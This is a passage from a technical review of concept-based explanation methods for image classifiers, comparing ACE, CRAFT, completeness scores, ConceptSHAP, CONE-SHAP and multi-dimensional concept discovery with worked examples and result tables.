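| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF had the highest average in every row, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. The study had nine groups of about 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. PCA preserved the predictions best but was the hardest for people to interpret.

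The k-means in these experiments also differs from ACE in that it clusters positions in whole images rather than segments. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues assume that the results are similar. The experiments isolate the effect of the clustering fairly well, but they leave out the effects of cutting, enlarging and trimming on ACE's concepts.

*CRAFT* includes a comparison with ACE. Participants studied images together with a classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted the classifier's answers for new images. A score of 1 means they did as well as people who had received no explanation. *CRAFT*'s concepts, shown without maps of where they occur, scored 1.38 for telling huskies from wolves, 1.12 for leaves and 0.88 for two species of fox. ACE scored 1.15, 1.05 and 0.78. For the foxes, people did worse with either explanation than with none. *CRAFT* did better than ACE each time,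 but the two methods differ in their image pieces, how they find concepts and how they measure importance, so the advantage can't be credited to mixtures alone.

NMF also involves arbitrary choices. The user must set the number of concepts. The factorization is generally not unique, and the usual algorithm finds only a local optimum, so the starting point can affect the result, as it does for k-means. NMF also requires activations that are never negative. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes in its account of CRAFT that networks using the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, meet this condition.

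### Clusters or sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also describes activations as mixtures. It is a small network that learns a large set of features and reconstructs each activation from only a few of them. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares sparse autoencoders with clustering for splitting a broad concept, such as "contains vegetables", into narrower ones, such as "contains onions" and "contains carrots".

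They used whole images rather than segments. In place of an ordinary classifier, they used models that learned from images labelled with the broad concepts and produced a separate vector for each concept in each image. The clustering method grouped these vectors, using the silhouette score to set the number of clusters, and gave each image one sub-concept, whereas the autoencoder could give an image several.

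They then trained new models to predict the discovered sub-concepts and compared the predictions with the datasets' own labels for narrower concepts, which they had left out of the original training. The scores below give the chance that a random image with the sub-concept ranks above a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Dataset | Clustering | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
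| Sums of handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Simple shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Bird species | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Rendered kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Only the difference for birds is clearly larger than the variation between runs. Allowing several sub-concepts makes obvious sense for kitchens, where onions and carrots can lie on the same counter, but the autoencoder's lead there is too small to be convincing.

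The comparison also gave each method an advantage. Clustering could use vectors from several models at once, but every cluster counted towards its score, matched to the label that fitted it best, while the autoencoder's features counted only if they fitted a label reasonably well. Hill and colleagues prefer the autoencoder mainly because it does not need repeated clustering to find the number of groups or a later step to merge duplicates.

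## Do the discovered concepts account for the model's predictions?

A TCAV score describes one concept at a time, so ten concepts can each have a high score and together still explain little of the model's predictions. Suppose a network recognises police vans mostly by a photo agency's watermark, while tyres, windows and eight other concepts each raise the class score very slightly. The slope of the class score along each of the ten CAVs is positive for every image, so all ten concepts have a TCAV score of 1. If ACE has missed the watermark, a reader can't tell from these scores.

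In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) measure how accurate a network remains when it has only the information about the concepts. They call this the *completeness* of the set of concepts.

Their example is an extreme case in which the model takes m independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and computes their XOR, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Each flip is a concept. Predicting the output requires knowing every flip, so someone who has correctly identified ten of eleven concepts can still only guess.

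TCAV would also miss these concepts. With two flips a and b, the smooth formula a + b − 2ab gives the XOR, and its slope in a is 1 − 2b. Of the two inputs with output 1, a = 1, b = 0 has slope +1 and a = 0, b = 1 has slope −1. The TCAV score of a is therefore 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect, although the model needs a to compute its output. An image classifier is unlikely to compute a function like this, so the example shows only that such a failure is possible.

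### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues reduce each image to a list of concept scores and check how well the network can classify it from that list:

1. **Divide the activations into parts.** Each position in a convolutional layer's output corresponds to a square patch of the image. For example, a late layer of VGG-16 has 7 × 7 positions with 512 channels each, so an image has 49 parts. Each part corresponds to a 164 × 164 patch of a 224 × 224 image. That is more than half of the picture, so the patches overlap heavily.
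2. **Compute the concept scores.** Each concept is a vector of length 1 in the space of the 512 channels. Its score for a part is the inner product with the part's activations, which are also scaled to length 1. Scores below a threshold β become zero, because a low value only means that the part does not resemble the concept. After another rescaling, ten concepts give 49 × 10 = 490 numbers per image.
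3. **Map the scores back.** A function g turns these numbers into a full set of activations, here 49 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer perceptron, a small neural network, with 500 hidden units.
4. **Finish the prediction.** The rest of the original network, which stays unchanged, classifies the image from the reconstructed activations.

The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the full network:

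completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

In symbols, with f for the first part of the network and h for the rest, which now outputs a score for every class:

η(c₁, …, c_m) = (max over g of P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = argmax h(f(x))] − a_r)

Here v(x) is the list of concept scores, y is the correct label and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a network for 50 classes is 90% accurate, and 68% accurate when predicting from the concept scores, the completeness is (0.68 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.75. In the XOR example, the completeness is 1 with all the flips and 0 with one missing.

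The formula uses the best possible g, but in practice we have to train one. If the training goes badly, the measured completeness will be too low.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two outputs, +1 and −1, need no training. The best accuracy is then

½ + ½ Σ |average output when c = ℓ| · P(c = ℓ)

where the sum runs over the two values ℓ of the concept. The best g simply picks the more common output for each value. Suppose half of the images contain the concept, and the model outputs +1 for 90% of these and 30% of the others. The best guess is then right for 80% of the images. If we count agreement with the model's own outputs, the completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

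In the same case, completeness can be misleading when one output is more common than the other. If the shares are 90% and 60%, the best guess is +1 whether or not the concept is present, so knowing the concept doesn't help. Always guessing +1 is right 75% of the time, and completeness is still 0.5 because the baseline is random guessing, which is right 50% of the time. A baseline that always picks the most common class would avoid this.

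The score also depends on the correct labels instead of the network's own outputs, as Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. If the network is 90% accurate and the reconstruction is also 90% accurate but makes its mistakes on different images, the two disagree on 20% of the images and the completeness is still 1. (Additive completeness, which some later methods use, is a different quantity: it concerns whether the concepts' contributions add up to the class score.)

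### Learning a complete set

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. Their method doesn't cut out superpixels or cluster anything. It starts from m vectors and adjusts them together with g by gradient descent, while the network itself stays fixed. The objective has three parts:

maximise log P(correct class | concept scores) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

The first part rewards completeness. The other two form the regularizer, which is supposed to make the concepts understandable:

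- *Closeness* is the average inner product between each concept and its K nearest patches in the training images. If it is high, the patches that represent a concept are similar to it, and so probably to each other. K is half the average number of images per class.
- *Overlap* is the average inner product between different concepts. Penalising it discourages duplicates.

The patches come from the activations of whole images, so the network never receives a superpixel enlarged on a grey background. The method also learns one set of concepts for all classes, while ACE learns a separate set for each class. But a patch that covers half the picture shows a concept imprecisely.

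The user has to choose λ₁ and λ₂. Yeh and colleagues recommend the largest values that keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. They used 0.1 for simple drawings and 10 for animal photos, where the deeper network made the optimisation harder. On the photos, completeness stayed above 0.9 for values between 2 and 20.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) objects to such terms because they may make a model look more interpretable than it is. If a network relies on patterns with no clear visual meaning, its concepts should also lack clear visual meaning, and a strong regularizer could hide this. The completeness term helps somewhat, since interpretable concepts that miss what the network uses should score lower. But a range of regularizer strengths gave high completeness on the photos, so completeness alone doesn't show which of the resulting concept sets is closest to how the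 network works.

### ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of a set among its concepts. It uses the *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory and was designed to split the proceeds of joint work fairly. We add the concepts one at a time, record how much each raises the completeness, and average over all possible orders. For a set C of m concepts, the formula is

s_i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S)]

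where the sum runs over all subsets S of C that do not contain concept i. The second bracket is what the concept adds to S, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly the concepts in S come before it.

The Shapley value is the only way of sharing out the score that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency:* the values add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- *Symmetry:* two concepts that add the same amount to every subset get the same value.
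- *Dummy:* a concept that never adds anything gets zero.
- *Additivity:* if we combine two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the values combine in the same way.

Additivity allows ConceptSHAP to be calculated for each class separately. The overall value is then the average over the classes, weighted by their number of images. Efficiency holds only if an empty set has a completeness of zero, which is not the case for unbalanced classes, as described above.

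For a small example, suppose a network recognises ships, and discovery returned wavy sea (A), calm sea (B) and a ship's hull (C). The two kinds of sea carry the same information. The completeness scores are:

| Set | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

There are six orders in which to add the concepts:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
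|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.267** | **0.267** | **0.267** |

All three concepts look equally important. If we merge A and B into one "sea" concept, only two orders remain. The sea adds 0.5 or 0.6, which averages 0.55, while the hull adds 0.3 or 0.2, which averages 0.25. The sea is now more than twice as important as the hull, although the network and the information in the concepts have not changed.

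Splitting the sea further, into three interchangeable copies like the three kinds of sea that Ghorbani and colleagues found, would put the hull first, with 0.275 against 0.175 for each copy. In ACE, copies of the sea fill the top of the ranking because each keeps its high TCAV score, but with ConceptSHAP they rank lower because they share the credit. A ConceptSHAP ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the duplicates were handled.

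### Recovering known shapes

Yeh and colleagues first tested their method on drawings where they knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in a drawing with probability 0.5, in a random colour and place. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label was the XOR of the second and third shapes.

Each method had to return five concepts. For each concept, participants saw the ten nearest patches and chose the shape they had in common from the list of 15. The 20 participants were graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each judged two methods, so eight people judged each one:

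| Method | Correct shapes, out of 5 | Answers matching the most common answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| K-means on patches | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE on superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 |

People agreed with each other almost as often about ACE's concepts as about the new method's, but two of ACE's five concepts were wrong. One cause was that two of the five showed the same shape.

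Plain k-means also did better than ACE here. Yeh and colleagues formed 15 clusters for ACE and used TCAV scores to choose five, but formed exactly five for k-means. The TCAV selection may therefore explain part of ACE's worse result, especially since five of the 15 labels involve an XOR.

The setting also favoured the new method because the relevant shapes were independent of each other, a small set of them determined the labels exactly, and every method received the correct number of concepts. All eight people judged the same five concepts, so the perfect score does not show that a second run would find the same concepts again. But the result shows that optimising for completeness can recover the right concepts, including ones that matter only in combination.

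### Animals and film reviews

The second experiment used Animals with Attributes, a dataset of photos in 50 animal classes, and an Inception-V3 network that was 90% accurate on it. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts from 26,905 training photos. Whenever two concept vectors had an inner product above 0.95, meaning they were within about 18 degrees of each other, they removed one, which left 53. Two concepts slightly further apart are both kept and share credit, so the cutoff affects the ConceptSHAP ranking.

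Many concepts were important for several classes. One showed grass and was important for several animals. Another showed oval heads with large round eyes and was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels. A third showed more rectangular heads and was important for lions, tigers and gorillas. ACE can't find such links directly because it analyses each class separately.

The method had higher completeness than ACE, k-means and PCA on both the drawings and the photos. We would expect this, because it was the only one trained to maximise completeness. Removing the completeness term from its objective lowered its completeness considerably.

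The evidence that people can understand these concepts is weaker. Yeh and colleagues report no user study with the photos, and they show only concepts whose nearest patches passed a threshold for closeness. An important concept can fail this threshold, so the published examples probably look tidier than the full set of 53.

Their third experiment, on text, helps clarify what ConceptSHAP measures. A network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and four concepts had a completeness of 0.97. Yeh and colleagues added phrases typical of each concept to the end of the test reviews. Harsh criticism ("wasting my time") lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while milder negative phrases lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the mild concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 compared with 0.280. They suggest that the mild concept helps with reviews that are only slightly negative.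 ConceptSHAP therefore reflects how many predictions a concept helps to get right, which can differ from how much it changes a single prediction.

The four published values add up to 0.901, but the efficiency axiom requires them to add up to 0.97. Yeh and colleagues do not explain the gap.

### Can meaningless directions be complete?

A high completeness score could come from g instead of the concepts. In the VGG-16 example with ten concepts, g has about 261,000 weights if it handles each position separately, and about 12.8 million if it maps all the scores at once, as the definition describes.

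Suppose that a layer has three channels, but its activations always have the form (t, 2t, 3t). A randomly chosen direction, say (0.5, −0.2, 0.9), gives a score of 0.5t − 0.4t + 2.7t = 2.8t. Dividing by 2.8 gives t, from which we can rebuild all three activations, so one meaningless direction is enough for a completeness of 1.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove the general case in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the activations a lie in an r-dimensional subspace with basis U, then r or more random directions, collected in a matrix P, almost always give scores c = Pa from which

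a = U(PU)⁺c

recovers the activations exactly. The ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which undoes PU. What matters is r, which can be much smaller than the number of channels. The activations of real networks lie near such a subspace at best, but a related theorem covers curved surfaces.

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied models that convert a trained network's activations into scores for named concepts and then learn a new classifier on those scores. Random directions reached competitive accuracy on bird photos and on CIFAR, a collection of small images. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found a similar result with concepts defined by random boundaries through the pixel values of small images. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts, even when each concept was scored only as yes or no, although graded scores always did better.

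These experiments didn't use Yeh and colleagues' score, which has a threshold that discards some of the information needed for exact reconstruction. With β = 0, about half of the random scores would become zero, so exact reconstruction would probably need roughly twice as many directions. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a later version of the definition without the threshold, and the proof applies directly to that version.

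In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested the completeness score by gradually replacing the concepts in an explanation with random ones, which should make it less faithful to the network. The score failed this test. They also object that a reader would have to compute g in their head to get from the concepts to the prediction. And because the score ignores the concepts' importance values, an explanation can rank the concepts badly and still count as complete.

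Their replacement, SURF, predicts the class scores with a sum of the concepts weighted by their importance values, without training anything, and compares the results for all classes. SURF passed the check. It is stricter than completeness but tests a somewhat different property, because it requires both that the information is present and that a simple calculation can extract it.

Kůr and colleagues offer a partial defence of flexible maps. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using k-means, PCA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder. They then trained maps from the concepts to the network's outputs that were more flexible than each method's own way of rebuilding the activations. These maps reduced the error by at most about 9%, and for k-means before the last layer they didn't reduce it at all. So if the concepts come from a method that tries to preserve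 the activations, a more flexible map probably adds little.

But this does not answer the objection about random directions, which Kůr and colleagues did not test. They also prove that if the activations can be reconstructed well from the concepts, so can the outputs. Completeness can therefore be high because the concepts preserve the activations, whatever the directions mean.

The objection matters most for large sets of concepts. A small number of random directions is likely to lose much of the information, so the score can separate better small sets from worse ones, as it did for the drawings. An obvious control is to report the completeness of an equal number of random directions alongside that of the concepts. If g is well trained, a low score is more informative than a high one, because it means that even a flexible map couldn't recover the information needed for the network's predictions.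 Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar suggest looking for more concepts when the score is low.

### Complete but hard to understand

A complete set of concepts can be useless as an explanation even if none of its directions are random. Suppose a network classifies 50 animals, and we use the weights in its final weighted sum as concepts, with one direction per class. Those 50 directions are enough to recover nearly every prediction, but the "concept" for rabbits would be whatever makes the network predict "rabbit". Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for 50 classes, so the number alone doesn't rule out concepts much like these. Their finding that several classes share the same concepts is better evidence against it.

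Different sets of concepts can also be equally complete. If a sea score and a hull score together are complete, then so are their sum and difference, because g can recover the original scores from them. But a direction for "sea plus hull" would be much harder to recognise in a set of patches. Yeh and colleagues prove that PCA maximises a version of completeness under very strict conditions, yet its concepts were the hardest to interpret in the ICE experiments.

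*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) shows that classical methods are guaranteed to find the true concepts without labels if the concepts vary independently and their distributions are not bell-shaped. If concepts tend to occur together, the guarantee requires further assumptions about how the images are generated. The shapes in Yeh and colleagues' drawings were independent, but in photos, grass and rabbits tend to appear together. The method's success with the drawings is therefore a weak guide to what it finds in photos.

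Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may rely on patterns that are hard to explain. Other possible explanations are that the regularizer was too weak or that the optimisation found a mixture of patterns that are each understandable.

### CONE-SHAP

Computing exact Shapley values requires the completeness of every subset of concepts. For 53 concepts there are 2⁵³ subsets, about 9 quadrillion, and strictly speaking each one needs its own g. Yeh and colleagues used KernelSHAP, which evaluates a sample of subsets and estimates the values by regression. They do not say whether they trained a new g for each subset. Reusing the g trained on the full set would take much less computation but could understate the completeness of small subsets, because that g was not trained with concepts missing.

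*Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation in a different way and returns to ACE's segments. Its method, CONE-SHAP, finds concepts much as ACE does, but with 20 clusters per class, and then gives each segment a Shapley value. These values divide up the fall in the class logit when segments are hidden, so they do not measure completeness.

When segments can replace each other, the Shapley value measures their importance better than hiding them one at a time. Suppose that in the earlier police van example, where the network recognises the van from either its logo or its tyres, the logit falls by 10 only if both are hidden. Hiding one at a time would then give both segments zero. The Shapley value gives each segment 5, the average of the drop when it is hidden first (0) and when it is hidden second (10).

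An image has too many segments to try every combination, so CONE-SHAP assumes that a segment interacts only with its neighbours. Its neighbours are the segments next to it and any others in the image that belong to the same cluster. CONE-SHAP draws five neighbours at random and tries each of their 32 combinations with and without the segment.

This shortcut would fail for our van. If the logo is on the door and doesn't touch a tyre, the two are not neighbours, so CONE-SHAP would rate both at zero. It captures combinations only within a small area or among similar segments.

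A concept's score for the class is the average value of its segments. For a single photo, CONE-SHAP adds up the values of the concept's segments in that photo, which ACE cannot do. In one photo of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a score of 0.49. In another photo, where the front window was not visible, the jeep's body was most important.

Li and colleagues compared the rankings on 20 ImageNet classes with Inception-V3, using ACE's deletion and insertion tests. "Occlusion" hides one segment at a time, and "Monte Carlo" estimates Shapley values by random sampling without the restriction to neighbours. The table shows the network's accuracy in per cent:

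| | ACE | Occlusion | Monte Carlo | CONE-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top concept removed | 61.0 | 34.6 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Top five removed | 17.9 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Only top concept shown | 11.6 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Only top five shown | 48.6 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 67.8 |

CONE-SHAP did best in every row, but simple occlusion achieved most of the same gain. With the top five concepts shown, occlusion beat ACE by 13 points and CONE-SHAP beat it by 19. Occlusion and CONE-SHAP both rank concepts by what happens when segments are hidden, and the tests also hide segments, so both have an advantage over TCAV scores. If missingness bias distorts the ranking, it distorts the test in a similar way.

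The comparison may also have put ACE at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues clustered the segments by their activations in the average-pooling layer, just before the final weighted sum. If they also computed ACE's TCAV scores there, each CAV's score could only be 0 or 1.

Both types of neighbour seem to help a little. With the top five concepts shown, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.0% without adjacent segments and to 66.4% without segments from the same cluster. Li and colleagues give no measure of the variation between runs, so these differences could be due to chance.

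They also propose three criteria for the scores themselves. *Faithfulness* is the correlation between a concept's score and how much hiding that concept lowers the network's output, divided by the concept's number of segments. For the top five concepts, it was 0.95 for CONE-SHAP, 0.92 for occlusion and 0.45 for ACE. *Coherency* is the correlation between a concept's score and how closely its segments match the activations of their whole images. Ghorbani and colleagues use the word differently. CONE-SHAP reached 0.93 and ACE 0.41. With only five concepts per class, a change in one score can change these correlations a lot.

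*Complexity* is the entropy of the five scores, which is highest when they are all equal. Li and colleagues count a low value as better because the scores then separate the concepts more clearly. ACE scored 1.594, close to the maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.609, so its top five concepts had almost identical scores, while CONE-SHAP scored 1.262. ACE's scores are therefore of little help to a user who wants a ranking. But if a network relies equally on five concepts, the correct scores have the highest possible complexity, and this criterion would penalise them.

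## What do trained segmentation models and multi-dimensional concepts add?

ACE represents each concept by a single direction in activation space, and its TCAV scores don't sum to a meaningful total. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* replaces the direction with a subspace, a flat region through the origin that can have many dimensions, and splits the class score exactly among the subspaces. A 2025 successor, HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), applies the method to segments from a trained segmentation model.

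The argument for subspaces is that examples of one concept can vary a lot. Basketball shirts come in many colours, and a method limited to single directions may need a separate concept for each. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022), the forerunner of MCD, compared five subspaces with five PCA directions for the basketball class in VGG-16. The subspaces were recognisable as shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. The PCA directions were often incoherent, and none of them isolated the ball. The comparison was made by eye and covered only a few classes.

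### Sparse subspace clustering

Like ICE, MCD treats the activations at each position of a late layer as a separate vector, which gives 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers per photo for ResNet50. Because it does not cut up the images, MCD can find concepts without enlarging segments or filling in grey around them. Vielhaben and colleagues also object that ACE draws its superpixels without using the network, so a segment may not correspond to anything the network represents.

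To find the subspaces, MCD uses *sparse subspace clustering*, which groups vectors by whether they can be built from each other instead of by how close they are. In the 2022 version, it works as follows:

1. Write each vector as a weighted sum of other vectors, using as few of them as possible. Vectors from the same subspace can usually do this with fewer terms than vectors from elsewhere.
2. Remove outliers, which are the vectors that need unusually large weights, and repeat step 1 without them.
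3. Link two vectors more strongly the larger their weights in each other's sums, then divide the resulting network of links where it is weakest. This is called *spectral clustering*.
4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep the main components as the axes of that concept's subspace. A rule of thumb sets the number of axes, which can differ between concepts.

Suppose that three vectors represent liveries, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and two represent wheels, a faint one at (0, 0, 1) and a strong one at (0, 0, 4). The third livery is twice the first plus the second, and the strong wheel is four times the faint one. Neither wheel can be built from the liveries, so the links separate the two groups. K-means with two clusters would instead put the strong wheel on its own and the faint wheel with the liveries, because that gives the lowest squared error.

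Real activations lie at best near such subspaces, so the groups will be less clean. The user still has to choose the number of clusters or a rule for setting it.

MCD then adds a *leftover subspace*, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts. The subspaces now fill the whole activation space, so any vector splits into one part per concept plus a leftover part. (This assumes that the concepts' subspaces don't overlap, which held in all the MCD experiments.) The length of a concept's part at each position shows where in the photo the concept is present.

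### Splitting the class score

Networks such as ResNet50 compute class scores from the last convolutional layer's activations by averaging over positions and then taking a weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so if the activations are split into parts that add up to the whole, the class score splits into one contribution from each part.

For a small example, take a layer with four channels. The "livery" concept is the plane of all vectors (a, b, 0, 0), and the "wheel" concept is the line of multiples of (1, 0, 1, 0). The leftover subspace is then the line of multiples of (0, 0, 0, 1). If a photo's averaged activations are (5, 1, 2, 3), the only possible split is

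(5, 1, 2, 3) = (3, 1, 0, 0) + (2, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 3)

Suppose that the final layer has the weights w = (1, 2, 1, −1) for police vans and adds a constant of 0.5. Each part's contribution is its inner product with w:

| Part | Activations | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Livery | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Wheel | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Leftover | (0, 0, 0, 3) | −3 |
| **Total** | (5, 1, 2, 3) | **6** |

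Adding the constant gives 6.5, exactly the network's logit for this photo. This is *additive completeness*.

Additive completeness holds for every photo and needs no labels or training. The accuracy-based completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, by contrast, gives one number for a whole dataset, and computing it requires correct labels and a trained map from the concepts back to the activations.

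But the contributions add up exactly whatever the subspaces mean, because the leftover part absorbs everything the concepts miss. If clustering had returned (0, 1, 1, 0) as the wheel direction, the livery would contribute 3 and the wheel 6, and the leftover part would still bring the total to 6. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are right. The size of the leftover contribution is more informative. In a police van photo from the MCD experiments, the five concepts looked like windows with livery, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. All five contributed positively, the first two by far the most. The leftover part mainly covered the background and contributed negatively.

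### How much of the weights do the concepts cover?

For a whole class, MCD splits the weights instead of the activations. The measure is

η = 1 − |w_leftover|² / |w|²

In the example, w has a squared length of 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 7 and its leftover part has a squared length of 1, so η = 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86. The MCD researchers call this a completeness score too, but *weight coverage* describes it better. In most of their experiments, they added concepts until η reached 0.5.

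They tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes with a ResNet50 that had been trained with an improved procedure. This is what each way of finding concepts needed to reach η = 0.5 (the last column multiplies the two averages before it):

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Dimensions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 |
| K-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 |
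| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 |

The researchers stress that PCA needs 30 times as many concepts, which matters to someone who has to look through them. But PCA uses the fewest total dimensions of the three methods, so the multi-dimensional method needs fewer concepts because each one contains dozens of directions. The researchers judged, again by eye, that the k-means concepts were too broad and hard to tell apart.

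MCD's subspaces covered 50% of the squared weights, more than the roughly 10% that a random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would cover on average.

Weight coverage ignores how strongly the network activates each direction. If the fourth channel in the example were zero in every photo, the leftover part would contribute nothing, yet η would still be 0.86. In the MCD results for the beach wagon class, η with five concepts was 0.89 for a ResNet50 with its original training but only 0.49 for the one with the improved training. The researchers conclude that the newer network has a richer activation space, but η alone can't rule out that it has more weight on directions that are rarely active.

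### A theorem for approximate explanations

The split is exact only if we keep the leftover part, which a user who looks at five concepts ignores. In their September 2026 framework, Kůr and colleagues prove how far off the prediction can then be. Their result covers any method that can compute concept values from the activations and rebuild the activations from those values. This includes MCD, NMF, PCA and sparse autoencoders, as well as ACE's clustering if we rebuild each segment's activations as the centre of its cluster.

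As before, f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network. The theorem relates three errors, each a root mean square over a set of images:

- R, the *reconstruction error*, is the difference between the activations and the rebuilt activations.
- F, the *fidelity error*, is the difference between the network's output and the output that h gives for the rebuilt activations.
- M, the *model completeness error*, is the smallest output error that any map from the concept values could achieve.

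The theorem states that

M ≤ F ≤ L · R

The main assumption is that h is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, which means that changing the activations by some distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. The errors also have to be finite. The proof has two steps. First, M can't be larger than F, because rebuilding the activations and applying h is one of the maps that M allows. Second, h can increase the reconstruction error by at most a factor of L.

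For a logit that is a weighted sum, L is the length of w. If we drop the leftover part in the van example, R is 3 and L is √7 ≈ 2.65. The theorem's upper bound on the error is then 7.9, while the actual error is 3. If we include the leftover part, R and the other two errors are all zero, so MCD's exact split is a special case.

If the map from the concept values to the output is linear apart from a constant, the contributions add up exactly to the output for the rebuilt activations. Their sum then differs from the network's true output by F, which is at most L · R. A curved map adds a further error, which Kůr and colleagues bound using the amount of curvature.

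They checked the bounds on a ResNet-50. Before the final layer, F was about a quarter of the theorem's bound. One step earlier, where the activations are larger, it was about a tenth, so the bound is loose but still informative. For a decoder with curvature, the bound on the contributions was hundreds of times larger than the true error, so it is useless in practice.

Kůr and colleagues state that the guarantees do not concern meaning. Treating each of the 2,048 channels as a "concept" would satisfy the theorem perfectly, with R = 0, but explain very little to a person.

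### HU-MCD: segments from a trained model

MCD shows its concepts as maps on the layer's coarse grid, enlarged to the size of the photo, so they appear as blocks that often don't follow the edges of objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* therefore returns to segments, but takes them from the Segment Anything Model (SAM) instead of SLIC. SAM is a large pretrained network that outlines the objects and regions in a photo, including kinds of objects it has not seen in training. It can follow the edge of a white dog in the snow, which a superpixel might miss.

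HU-MCD works in five steps:

1. **Selecting masks.** SAM proposes masks at several levels of detail, for example a whole van and its windows. HU-MCD takes the most detailed division of each photo and keeps masks that cover at least 1% of it. The experiments used 400 training photos per class.
2. **Computing activations.** Each segment goes through the network with HU-MCD's version of layer masking, so it keeps its size and place in the photo. In ResNet50, the band of surroundings that this version lets in is about three pixels wide.
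3. **Clustering.** Sparse subspace clustering groups the segments. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per photo.
4. **Building subspaces.** As in MCD, PCA gives each cluster a subspace, and a leftover subspace takes the rest.
5. **Scoring.** HU-MCD assigns each segment to the concept with the largest part in its activations. The inner product of that part with the class weights gives the segment's relevance. A concept's importance in a photo is the average relevance of its segments.

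HU-MCD's rule for the number of clusters avoids an arbitrary constant like ACE's 25, but it uses the number of segments per photo when it should use the number of distinct patterns across all photos. Suppose half of the photos show a van, a road and a building, and the other half show a van, a lawn and the sky. Every photo has three segments, so HU-MCD would form three clusters for five patterns.

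The scoring also weakens additive completeness. The class score for one segment's activations still splits exactly among the subspaces, but the segоments' scores may not add up to the photo's score, because the network processes each segment separately and its earlier layers are nonlinear. The relevance scores are therefore better suited to ranking concepts within a photo than to accounting for its whole logit.

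HU-MCD uses weight coverage for the class as a whole, as MCD does. In an illustration in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, the concepts cover 0.66 of the squared weights, leaving about a third outside them.

### Can people tell the concepts apart?

An online study with 41 people compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD. Each question showed a photo with one region highlighted and five groups of examples, each representing a concept of the same class. The five concepts were chosen at random from the ten most influential, and participants had to pick the group the region belonged to. Each person answered five questions per method. Participants also marked which concepts they could recognise and named those in one or two words.

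| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct name | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
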